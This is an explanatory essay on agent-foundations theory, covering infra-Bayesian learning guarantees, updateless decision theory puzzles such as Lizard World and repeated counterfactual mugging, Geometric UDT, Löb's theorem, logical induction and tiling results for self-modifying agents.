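*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* criticizes the behavior that such guarantees allow. People learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of everything else. Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to explain how, but according to the essay, an infra-Bayesian agent may still touch the stove.

Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 1 when it touches a hot stove, and that other misfortunes can cause losses of up to 10 a day. The agent's only hypothesis is that the stove burns, and anything else may happen, so in the worst case it loses 10 a day even if it never touches the stove. Suppose it then touches the stove on every day without other misfortune. An adversary would never allow such a day, because the agent would lose only 1 instead of 10. The worst case is therefore still 10 a day and the policy has no regret,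 even though the agent would burn its hand on most days in a world where most days go well.

The guarantee still holds, since 1 is less than 10, but it is a very low standard for a world that is not adversarial. A more detailed hypothesis raises the standard, and it need not be exact. Suppose misfortunes happen only on days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, and on all such days, which make up about 61% of the total. The agent has no hypothesis that describes this pattern, but it has one in which days divisible by 4 or 9 are free of misfortune. Under that hypothesis, the most an adversary can do to an agent that avoids the stove is to strike on the other two thirds of days, for an average loss of 6.67. If the agent touched the stove every day whenever it saw the true pattern, the adversary could produce that pattern and cause an average loss of 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. This is more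 than 6.67, so the policy would have regret, and the guarantee rules it out.

According to the essay, hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and everything else costs at most *c* a day on average" probably don't solve the problem, because the average has to cover some period. If good and bad spells keep getting longer, they eventually violate any limit on the average over a fixed period. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would allow hypotheses such as "the stove burns you for the first half of your life and then produces gold", which the agent could test only by being burned for half its life.

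The author calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak" but thinks the theory is plausibly a step forward. This suggests that infra-Bayesianism makes realizability a matter of degree. The agent no longer needs an exact hypothesis, but it still needs one detailed enough to explain most of the good things that happen to it. Nobody knows how much detail that requires in a realistic world.

### Learning by thought

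Kosoy accepts that no agent can learn safely in a world with traps. She proposes separating two kinds of learning. An agent can learn about the physical world only by acting, and some actions are irreversible. But it can learn about mathematics, including the likely results of its own plans, by calculating, and if a calculation goes wrong, it can do another.

She has sketched an agent that works in two phases. In the first, a learning program runs thought experiments on a simulator and receives no observations from outside. It uses the results to write a second program, which acts in the world in the second phase. An engineer does something similar by calculating from the plans whether a bridge will hold, instead of driving a lorry across it.

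For this to work, the agent must have plenty of computing power, and its thinking must have no side effects that matter. Kosoy defends the second condition on grounds of fairness, arguing that we should judge an agent by its decisions, not by its internal thought process. Her solution to traps therefore relies on an assumption similar to the one the tiling theorems need.

By thinking, the agent learns how to carry out the best plan *according to its prior* about the physical world. This is valuable, since a real agent cannot just look up that plan. But if the prior is wrong, the plan can fail even if the agent reasons perfectly. An agent with a dogmatic prior would reason without error to the conclusion that it should do nothing, and no amount of thought would help an agent that had to choose between A and B without any evidence.

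### The dispute with the sanity-check view

Someone who shares Kosoy's view can object that Demski leaves the riskiest cases, in which the assumptions fail, to his informal second test. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to worry about those cases. An algorithm designed for random errors that follow a bell curve often does only slightly worse when they don't, but one designed for an environment without traps may fail catastrophically, because its design ignores catastrophes. They suggest that the no-traps assumption "may have led us entirely astray" about how to explore.

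Demski could reply that his second test catches this failure. UCB begins by trying every machine once, so we can easily see that it would try a lethal one. The complaint would then be that theorists neglected the second test, even though the method includes it.

The learning theorist can also object that tiling theorems assume the agent has beliefs it may have no way to acquire. In Theorem 3, the agent is certain that its later choice will fit the best joint plan. Kosoy would want a proof that some agent comes to believe this from experience, and only when it is true. Demski has some sympathy with this, since he would give up calibration for realistic guarantees about learning.

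His best answer is that learning theorists also make unrealistic assumptions. The guarantees for UCB and for infra-Bayesian agents all assume in some form that the world has no traps, which nobody believes. Mentee does without this assumption, but only with the help of a mentor who already avoids traps. If learning theorists may assume a world without traps, it is hard to see why a study of self-modification may not assume a world without inspectors.

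Weaker assumptions also tend to bring weaker conclusions. The courier who takes the tunnel forever has a more realistic guarantee than the gambler with her slot machines, but is guaranteed much less. Kosoy's standard is harder for some theories to meet than for others. For example, an updateless agent, which keeps choosing according to its prior whatever it observes, may fail to learn even in a world without traps.

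## Can an updateless agent learn?

Theorists who say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging take the agent's prior from the problem description. In that prior, the coin is fair, Omega is reliable, and nothing else matters. A real agent would have started with much vaguer beliefs and had to learn about Omega. Demski writes in *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* that such an agent pays only if it has learned a fair amount about the world, its evidence makes it confident that it faces this problem, and no other possibility in its original prior sways its choice. He finds the third condition implausible.

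An updateless agent can respond to evidence, but it uses its prior to choose how to respond, so a possibility it has since ruled out keeps its original weight. This is a problem when such a possibility contains rewards for what the agent does in the actual world.

### Lizard World

Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives probability 1/2 to living on Earth and 1/2 to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, including what it would do on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it a counterfactual mugging with Nesov's original stakes, a loss of $100 if the coin lands heads and a gain of $10,000 if it lands tails.

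At these stakes a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth. Since Earth has a prior probability of 1/2, the agent values the policy at $2,475. Refusing gives this up but earns the lizards' reward *L* with probability 1/2. The agent therefore refuses if *L*/2 is more than $2,475, or equivalently if *L* is more than $4,950. It can see that there are no lizards around, but this doesn't change the calculation.

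Less probable lizards have the same effect if they pay enough:

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses Omega |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about $4.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $4.95 billion |

An updateful agent would refuse Omega too, because it knows how the coin landed. But other imaginary creatures might reward behaviour that makes no sense on Earth under any theory, such as hopping to work. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn. He worries that a broad prior will contain many such creatures, and that an updateless agent will obey them.

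One commenter objected that there may be an anti-lizard world for every lizard world, so that the rewards and punishments cancel. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he did not expect everything to cancel. Large rewards cancel only if their probabilities match very closely. If lizards who pay $1 billion for refusing have a probability of 0.0011, and anti-lizards who pay $1 billion for accepting have a probability of 0.0010, then refusing has a net expected value of $100,000, about twenty times what the agent could expect from Omega.

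### Is the prior to blame?

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that updateful agents have this problem as well. A Bayesian might start with a high probability that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all his life. A reasonable prior would give such a god a low probability, and Dai asked why it would not do the same for the lizards. He considers what our priors should contain to be a philosophical question, and doubts that it has much to do with learning.

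Demski answered that updateful agents have three remedies. Evidence can count against a strange hypothesis, a preference for simple hypotheses can give it a low prior probability, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. None of these helps much with Lizard World. Evidence and correction don't change its prior weight. A preference for simple hypotheses would help if the hypothesis had to single out Earth, which takes a long description, but the lizards might reward the same behaviour in a great many worlds.

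Dai's example is stronger than this answer allows, because a god who never intervenes leaves no evidence for an updateful agent to learn from. The agent with a dogmatic prior in the previous section had the same difficulty. Lizard World is different because it predicts that the agent will see lizards, and the agent sees none. An updateful agent has to worry only about strange hypotheses that fit what it has seen, while an updateless agent also has to worry about those that don't. Dai can still say that the solution is a better prior, but that prior would have to be right about the lizards before the agent had observed anything.

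As a compromise, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* proposes that agents keep updating at least until they know what their designers know. Otherwise, it argues, they pay a "tax" to universes that their designers already know are not ours. It likewise recommends that people who want to adopt UDT do so relative to their recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. If their evidence had by then reduced the probability of Lizard World to one in a billion, the lizards would have to offer almost $5 trillion. But any false possibility that an agent has not ruled out by the time it adopts UDT will keep its weight from then on.

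### The same coin every week

In Demski's other example, which involves no exotic worlds, Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week for which it predicted the agent would have paid on heads.

UDT recommends paying every time. Suppose the agent values money 1% less for each week it has to wait. In today's money, paying forever costs $10,000 if the coin landed heads and brings in $1,000,000 if it landed tails, so its expected value under the prior is $495,000. Demski expects many readers to accept the first few payments but feel foolish by the hundredth, because they will have paid $10,000 to benefit a world that never existed.

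He then replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that has not worked out the digit may think that 0 and 1 are equally likely. But once the agent knows that the digit is 0, it is paying for the sake of a world in which π has a different value. That world is impossible, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails.

These examples did not persuade everyone. Dai saw nothing wrong with how UDT behaves in the repeated mugging. Another commenter compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The arithmetic supports this comparison, since each week is worth $4,950 by the prior, regardless of how many weeks have passed. A third commenter was willing to pay when Omega used a coin but leaned towards never paying when it used a digit of π, because a different value of π would conflict with other things he had observed. Demski conceded that the repeated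 mugging conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and came to prefer Lizard World as an argument.

### Two definitions of learning

Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior, and let *P*ₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it observed up to week *n*. Demski defines learning for an updateless agent in two ways.

*Learning-UDT.* For each *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to *P*ₙ.

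*Eventual Learning.* In week *t*, the agent follows UDT but uses *P*_f(t) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) keeps growing without limit.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent is updateless about recent events and updates on older ones. For example, it might always use the beliefs it would have had a year ago, and its original prior during the first year. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, this agent always pays, because the beliefs it uses are too old to include the latest toss. If Omega keeps using the first week's toss and it landed heads, the agent pays for 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then stops. The definition doesn't require a delay, so an ordinary updateful agent, with *f*(*t*) = *t*, also satisfies it. Demski has in mind a slower agent that eventually learns to pay when Omega uses independent coins.

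The drawback is that the agent no longer tiles. Under its original prior, the payments it will refuse to make after the first year are worth about $293,500, so before the toss it would pay any smaller amount to bind its later self to keep paying. We can't attribute this failure to an unfair world, because Omega responds only to what the agent would do.

Learning-UDT avoids this conflict because it requires the original prior to agree, in the long run, with all the later beliefs. But no agent can satisfy it when Omega uses one coin forever. After some point, every decision would have to be best under both *P*₀ and *P*₁, but paying is best under *P*₀, and refusing is best under *P*₁, which includes the result of the toss. So Learning-UDT constrains the prior, which must not give much weight to problems like this one.

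Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, although people who apply UDT to decision problems assume that the agent has learned what problem it faces. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

He also answered the complaint that an agent which updates would want to make itself updateless. He suspected that an updateless agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself too, out of ignorance. Theorem 1, which came later, makes this answer harder to defend for UDT 1.1. The lizards reward behaviour, so Policy Fairness holds, and the agent that refuses Omega because of them does not want to rewrite itself. It therefore tiles even though it does not learn. An agent that follows Eventual Learning does not tile.

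### Bounded entanglement

Instead of changing the decision theory, we can assume that the agent's prior limits cross-branch entanglement, so that the agent's actions in one course of events cannot keep affecting its payoff in another forever. Demski compares this to the assumption that there are no traps.

The comparison holds mathematically. Suppose Omega uses one coin forever, and let *p* be the fraction of weeks in which the agent pays if the coin lands heads. On heads, the agent gets $100*p* a week less than an agent that never pays. On tails, it gets $10,000(1 − *p*) a week less than an agent that would always have paid. No value of *p* makes both shortfalls zero, just as no agent could avoid regret in both of the environments where one first action was ruinous. In those environments, the agent had to choose before it knew which one it was in, but here the problem remains even though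 the agent knows how the coin landed.

Limiting entanglement removes the conflict. Suppose Omega replaces the coin once a year. UDT still recommends paying every week. Any result the agent learns by week *n* stops mattering within a year, and from then on the agent faces only coins that are fair under *P*ₙ, so *P*ₙ also recommends paying. Classic UDT therefore satisfies Learning-UDT in this environment, and it earns $4,950 a week on average over both sides of the coins.

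Demski suspects that we may be able to justify the assumption as well as use it. Entanglement depends on what the agent believes, because the agent has to believe that Omega's simulation accurately shows what it would have done. An agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time, so it might satisfy some version of the assumption automatically. But limiting the number of beliefs does not limit how much each one covers. The single belief that Omega will use this coin every week entangles two courses of events forever.

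### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

Without entanglement, UDT handles evidence well. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times in front of the agent, then tosses it once more. If this final toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay $100.

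In Version A, Omega decides whether to pay based on what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the *same* demonstration tosses. If the agent's estimated probability of heads is *h*, paying gains $100 with probability 1 − *h* and costs $10 with probability *h*. The agent should therefore pay if 100(1 − *h*) > 10*h*, or *h* < 10/11. After nine heads in ten demonstration tosses, the estimate is 10/12 and the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12 and the agent should refuse. An agent that had updated on the demonstration but remained updateless about the final toss would do the same.

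In Version B, Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the chance that the agent would pay, averaged over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. The agent should then pay even after ten heads in a row. Such a run has a prior probability of 1/11, so a policy of paying after it costs $10 × 1/11 × 11/12, or 83 cents on average. But the policy raises Omega's chance of paying by 1/11 whenever the final toss lands tails, which is worth $100 × 1/11 × 1/2, or $4.55 on average.

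UDT 1.1 therefore acts as if it had updated on some information exactly when Omega's reasoning about the agent takes that information into account. More generally, we can divide an action's expected utility into one part for each observation the agent might have made. If the agent's choice after one observation has a negligible effect on how likely the other observations are and on what it receives after them, the choice changes only the part for that observation, so the agent picks whatever looks best given what it has seen.

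The critic in Demski's essay counts this in UDT's favour. He says that UDT departs from the best action in its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that a requirement to learn would make it ignore good reasons. Demski replies that a "prior reason" is not the same as a "good reason". The gain in Version B is real if the agent's beliefs about the coin and about Omega are right. We stipulate that they are when we set up a problem like this one, but an agent with a broad prior has no guarantee that its beliefs are right.

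The difficulty is worse for an agent with computational uncertainty. Demski and colleagues consider logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method's early probabilities can be almost anything because they come from so little computation, so committing to a course of action based on them would be arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated on its later thoughts whenever this is an advantage, as in Version A, but they don't yet know how to do this. It also isn't obvious what should count as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer.

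In a comment on the essay, Kosoy agrees that an agent cannot rely on its prior in every respect and also learn. She thinks it should rely on its prior about physics and learn about logic. The agent would then pay forever when Omega uses a coin, but eventually stop when Omega uses a digit of π. She believes that a no-regret condition in her own framework implies something like Eventual Learning, but leaves the proof to future work. Her distinction would not help with Lizard World, because whether one lives among lizards is a question about physics. There she, like Dai, has to depend on the agent having a good prior.

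### Paying some of the time

Martín Soto, the commenter who asked why nobody would punish an agent for revising its prior, has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic. He thinks the conflict has no general solution. An agent that updates exposes itself to cases where the information does harm, which he regards as a kind of trap, while an agent that doesn't update is bound forever by its initial beliefs. We cannot tell in advance, and in general, which updates are safe. Soto recommends turning from the formalism to its content and asking how we could best recognize traps while updating on everything else, given our own priors, our environment and what we have seen so far.

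Demski replied that an agent can accept Omega's offer finitely many times, or some fraction of the time, and so gain something from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one course of events. Soto answered that this compromise is possible across several decisions but not within any one of them, because each time the agent either acts on what it has learned or doesn't. He thought it misleading to suggest that an agent can get around this. Demski saw no contradiction between the two positions.

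If utility equals dollars, Soto's description is more accurate. An agent that pays in half the weeks loses half as much on heads and gains half as much on tails as one that always pays. So either always paying or never paying, depending on the agent's beliefs, is at least as good as any mixture. The agent would prefer a mixture only if it valued the two outcomes in some other way.

Demski's essay suggests one, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. We treat the possible courses of events as parties to a negotiation. The economist John Nash proposed that bargainers maximize the *product* of their gains, each measured against what that bargainer would get without a deal. In Demski's illustration, the agent starts with $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times, and each side would have nothing without a deal.

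| Times the agent says yes | Final wealth on tails | Final wealth on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should say yes twice. It limits its payments because each further $100 is a larger share of what it has left when the coin lands heads, not because it has learned anything between requests. One large request would raise the same issue as many small ones.

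The table also depends on what each side would have without a deal. Suppose this is the $500 they start with, which seems natural because the agent can always refuse. Any payment then leaves the heads side worse off, so it has no reason to agree to one. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and imagines that the payments might be part of a larger bargain.

### Open-minded updatelessness and Geometric UDT

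The idea Demski was defending comes from a 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who signs as SMK. LessWrong's entry on the subject, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes it as letting an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. In the original version, an agent could revise its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or thought further about how to set priors.

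Demski argues for this with the example of a machine meant to use its builders' prior. The builders have narrowed their prior to two candidates and can't tell which is right, but the machine will be able to. If it gave both candidates equal weight forever, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. So its builders would want it to learn which candidate is correct. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

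A commenter known as cousin_it replied that ordinary UDT can do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other means losing $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. If it has time, an updateless agent will run the computation and open the right envelope. Otherwise it will leave both alone. Demski answered, and later based *Geometric UDT* (2025) on that answer. In its example, a machine has to find out whether people value rainbows or puppies. The machine's prior gives each an equal chance, and it will observe the answer within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Here UDT sensibly makes whatever people turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

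The result changes if the two sets of values are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which means that they also apply to worlds other than the actual one. If people value puppies, for instance, they also care how many puppies the machine would have made if they had valued rainbows. Demski thinks this is hard to rule out. Someone who cares about what happens inside mathematical structures, for example, may care about structures that describe other worlds. If other worlds matter exactly as much as the actual one, the values become:

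| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows whatever it observes. Geometric UDT instead treats the two hypotheses as bargainers, and an updateful policy, here the one in the last row, as what they get without a deal. Always making rainbows would cost the puppy hypothesis 90, so the bargain rules it out. Nothing else improves on the last row for one hypothesis without making the other worse off, so the machine does as well by both hypotheses as it would by learning. (Making the wrong thing in each world gives the same totals, but the slightest extra concern for the actual world breaks the tie.)

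One commenter objected that if it really doesn't matter, under either hypothesis, which world the machine is in, it should just make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski answered that the even odds represent uncertainty about people's true values, and that he wants a guarantee in terms of those values, whatever they are. Geometric UDT guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than under an updateful machine, but it gives no such guarantee relative to UDT. If people value rainbows, Geometric UDT achieves 100 where UDT would have achieved 200. The two disagree about whether avoiding zero in the other case justifies that loss.

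The proposal also has a problem in Lizard World, where an updateful agent refuses Omega and so collects the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would lower the payoff under the lizard hypothesis, so no deal is possible, and an agent following the proposal refuses even if the lizards have a probability of one in a million and pay only a dollar. UDT would pay Omega in that case. The agent would pay too if its fallback policy updated on which world it was in while staying updateless about Omega's coin. But then its designer has already decided what the agent should update on, which was the original question.

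Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, whatever one gains the other loses. The product of gains is then zero at best, so the agent has no reason to prefer a deal that benefits all the other hypotheses over no deal. A very broad set of hypotheses may contain an opposite for every member. He suggests that the bargain might have to serve only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen to be very likely to include the true one.

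When the bargain does work, the policy can't be changed to do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. General theorems then imply that the policy maximizes expected utility under *some* prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior to distinguish it from the agent's honest one. Geometric UDT is therefore UDT with a different prior. This brings Demski closer to Dai, who already blamed the prior, though Dai would look for a better one through philosophy and Demski gets his from a formula.

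### What a proof would have to show

No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT if Omega may use a single coin forever. Demski's open problem is whether some rich prior excludes such cases and still lets the agent learn. A positive answer would require specifying a wide class of environments, including muggings with fresh coins, and constructing a prior that gives each of them positive probability. It would also require proving that UDT with this prior satisfies Learning-UDT, and that its average earnings in each environment approach those of the best policy. The earnings would have to count both outcomes of every coin flip, since otherwise paying Omega would count as a mistake.

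The mugging in which Omega replaces the coin every year gives this result for a class with one member. A larger class is harder because the limit on entanglement must also hold *between* its members. Even if Earth and Lizard World were each easy to learn on their own, a prior that contained both could still prevent the agent from learning on Earth. Demski says Diffractor has made some progress on the problem.

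An impossibility proof would show that every prior broad enough for learning also contains enough entanglement to mislead the agent forever in some ordinary environment. The only remaining option would then be to follow Soto's advice and study particular priors and environments. Lizard World is not such a proof, because rewards from different imaginary worlds might cancel and utility might have an upper limit. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, lizards with a probability of one in a million can outweigh only gains on Earth smaller than about a millionth. The proof would have to show that the damage inevitably extends to decisions with more at stake.

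## Do the conclusions survive when assumptions are weakened?

Soto's doubts about general solutions led to a further exchange with Demski in the discussion under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*. Demski takes part of Soto's point to be that theoretical work always needs simplifying assumptions. He agrees, but doesn't think this makes the work useless. He writes that theorists should keep making their assumptions more realistic, and that the "essential picture" often survives when they do.

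He gives two examples. In practice, Newton's theory of gravity makes most of the same predictions as general relativity, which replaced it. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms for probability theory justified much of what mathematicians had already done without them.

The comparison with Newton is encouraging because physicists can tell how far off his theory is. Over a century, Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree more than the theory predicts. Physicists also know that the errors become large in very strong gravity and at speeds close to that of light. Nobody can yet do this for a tiling theorem, except in simple cases like the robot that earns one cent for real soldering.

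Kolmogorov, by contrast, supplied axioms for a known result rather than replacing an unrealistic assumption with a better one. Two centuries earlier, Jacob Bernoulli had proved that the proportion of heads in a long series of tosses approaches the probability of heads, and his theorem follows from Kolmogorov's axioms. Theorem 1 similarly gives assumptions from which we can derive the intuition that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but Kolmogorov's case is little evidence that Theorem 1 will hold once its assumptions change. Both examples are also famous successes, so we can't infer from them how often the essential picture is lost.

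### Two tests for an idealised result

Philosophers of science ask the same question about models in biology and economics. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, compares two ways to find out whether a result depends on a model's simplifications. One is *de-idealization*, which replaces a simplification with something more realistic. For example, if a model predicts how fast a ball will be rolling at the bottom of a ramp but leaves out friction, we can add friction and see whether the prediction changes.

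A test of *derivational robustness* varies an assumption and checks whether the result still follows, even if none of the variants is more realistic than the others. For example, economists may have no evidence about which numbers to use in a model of how much people care about each other's income. If the model fits the facts for only a few numbers, the fit may be an artefact of choosing them.

Fuller argues that the right test depends on whether we know the best version of the assumption. When Newton calculated a planet's orbit, he assumed that it was the only planet, because the mathematics for several planets did not exist yet. We know the realistic assumption in this case, so we should add the other planets. The orbit remains very nearly an ellipse, since even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the sun's mass. It might be nothing like an ellipse if there were a second sun. But we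 have independent evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so it is no objection to Newton that his predictions would fail if it weakened with the cube.

Both tests apply to decision theory. Nobody can say which programming language AIXI should use, so its behaviour shouldn't depend heavily on the choice, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that it does. Tiling theorists more often know what a realistic assumption would be, such as that the computer is finite or that a soldering iron can slip, so they can check whether the theorem still holds under it.

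### From proofs to probabilities

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after finding a proof that it is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the agent's goal or change nothing important. The agent must find this proof in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic.

Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. It would like to reason as follows:

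1. The successor will act only if it finds a proof in *T* that its action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by inspecting the successor's design. If it could also see the proof the successor will find, it could check that proof and would not need the second line. But the Vingean principle requires it to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, so it has to rely on *T*'s proofs in general, which Löb's theorem prevents.

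**Löb's theorem.** If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* proves φ.

Inside *T*, we can infer φ from "*T* proves φ" only for statements that *T* proves anyway. If the successor could take any of a thousand actions, the agent could approve it by this argument only after proving that all thousand are safe, including the dangerous ones that the successor would never choose. If *T* proved the second line for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

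The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences.)

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves that it proves *L*. Together, these two results give a proof of φ.
2. One can carry out the argument in step 1 inside *T*. So *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves φ".
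3. We assumed that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then φ".
4. But that sentence is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*. By step 1, it also proves φ.

An agent can get around the theorem by giving its successor a weaker system, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation then has less mathematical power than the last, and after finitely many generations the system can't be weakened any further.

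Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a way to avoid this loss. They use an infinite series of systems, each with an axiom that whatever the next system proves is true. Without a further condition, the systems are so alike that renumbering can turn any proof in the first system into a proof in the second. The first system then proves its own reliability, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. To block the renumbering, they make the *n*th system's axiom apply only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove that it holds for every number, which the renumbering would require.

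Each agent can now approve a successor as powerful as itself, but it also has to believe that standard set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. One can prove in the first system that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number. The agent therefore concludes that the condition fails for some number, and so that set theory is inconsistent.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities, though Demski and colleagues note that he did not prove a tiling theorem for such agents. An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need a proof that everything its successor does will be safe. Suppose the successor is worth 100 if its reasoning is sound and nothing if it isn't, and the best alternative is worth 60. An agent that is 99% sure the reasoning is sound values the successor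 at 99 and builds it.

Demski has since lost interest in proof-based tiling. He expects theorems about probabilistic agents to be strong enough without such suspicious-looking devices, and he considers expected utility a better account of how agents choose. He would also rather prove that a whole system has some desirable property than that each of its actions is safe. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's may help explain how agents cooperate.

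In this case the main conclusion did not survive. The proof-based results suggested that an agent could not fully trust a successor like itself without some trick, but this turned out to depend on the demand for certainty. That was good news for the study of tiling, but it also shows how much one idealisation can affect a conclusion. Self-reference still causes difficulties for probabilistic agents, as in Theorem 3, where the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities.

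### From unlimited to limited computation

An agent that acts on probabilities needs to assign them to its own later choices and to the choices of other agents that are reasoning about it. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein made this possible with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is this program more likely than *p* to output 1?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself, with *p* = 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

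No real computer could do this. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, requires only an ordinary computer, although it is far too slow for practical use. It runs a market in mathematical statements, where a contract pays $1 if its statement is true and the price serves as the probability. The traders include every strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, and the algorithm sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. For example, suppose contracts on "the *n*th digit of π is 7", for digits that nobody has had time to compute, kept selling for 20 cents. A trader could profit by selling them forever, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, assuming that the digits have no pattern a fast program could find.

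A logical inductor has not worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, but its errors cannot keep following a pattern that a fast program could exploit. Its estimate of a quantity also gets ever closer to its prediction of its own later estimate, so it comes to defer to its later estimates.

Sam Eisenstat used this property to prove a limited tiling result. On each turn, his agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility is a known function of the whole infinite sequence of choices. The agent considers letting another program make its choices for a fixed number of turns, say ten. Eisenstat assumes that, in the long run, the agent values "I choose for myself" as highly as the particular action it goes on to choose, even if the other program made the last few choices. This assumption is related to Faith in Joint Argmax. It follows that the agent's expected gain from handing over control eventually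 shrinks to zero or becomes negative.

The proof works one turn at a time. The agent prefers its own choice on the present turn to the other program's because it always takes the action that looks better. It also expects that on the next turn its later self will prefer to make its own choice, and it defers to that later judgment. Repeating this step for ten turns shows that the agent prefers making all ten choices itself to having the other program make them.

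The researcher who wrote up this result then changed the proof one part at a time to see whether it still held. One change concerns the utility function. Because utility depends only on the actions, the agent can calculate what a different choice would have earned, but the calculation holds any prediction of its behaviour fixed. The agent therefore reasons as CDT does and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It could instead condition on its actions, as EDT does, but then it would have to estimate its utility given very improbable events. If both actions are equally likely on every turn, any sequence of twenty choices has a probability of about one in a million. A tiny error in the probabilities can then cause a large error in the estimated utility.

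The proof also fails if the rival program responds to its surroundings or to the agent's later beliefs, because the agent must be able to work out the program's choices in advance. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself only to programs it could already simulate, so the proof avoids almost everything that makes tiling hard.

The agent's trust in its later selves also depends on memory. Suppose the agent forgets its older actions and assumes that it did whatever it would normally have done. A later self that has forgotten when the other program took over will misjudge its situation, so the agent can't rely on that self's estimates. The agent can then trust its later selves for only a limited number of turns.

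Even with a perfect memory, the argument works only if the number of turns stays fixed while the agent learns. Suppose that on turn *n* each step of the argument introduces an error of 1/*n*. Over ten steps the errors add up to 10/*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, but over *n* steps they add up to 1, however long the agent has been learning. The write-up compares this to a swimmer who is sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stays ashore because she doesn't quite trust herself to keep going at every moment.

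Part of Eisenstat's conclusion would survive in a more realistic setting, since his agent can come to trust itself without an oracle. But the conclusion is much narrower than the one theorists wanted, and it leaves out the predictors and correlations that led them to UDT. No change to the proof would remove a further difficulty, which is that an agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes. If it never rewrites itself, it may never correct a false belief about what rewriting would do.

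*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed note whose results need checking, attempts to remove the assumption of unlimited computation from Theorem 3 itself. It replaces the certainties in the theorem with estimates that an agent learns by facing the same decision again and again. Errors in these estimates can make the agent want to modify itself, but their average over time shrinks to zero.

One version of the argument requires that the agent's present choice be no evidence about its later choice. The note gives the following payoffs to show why, with the two actions here called A and B:

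| | Later choice X | Later choice Y |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

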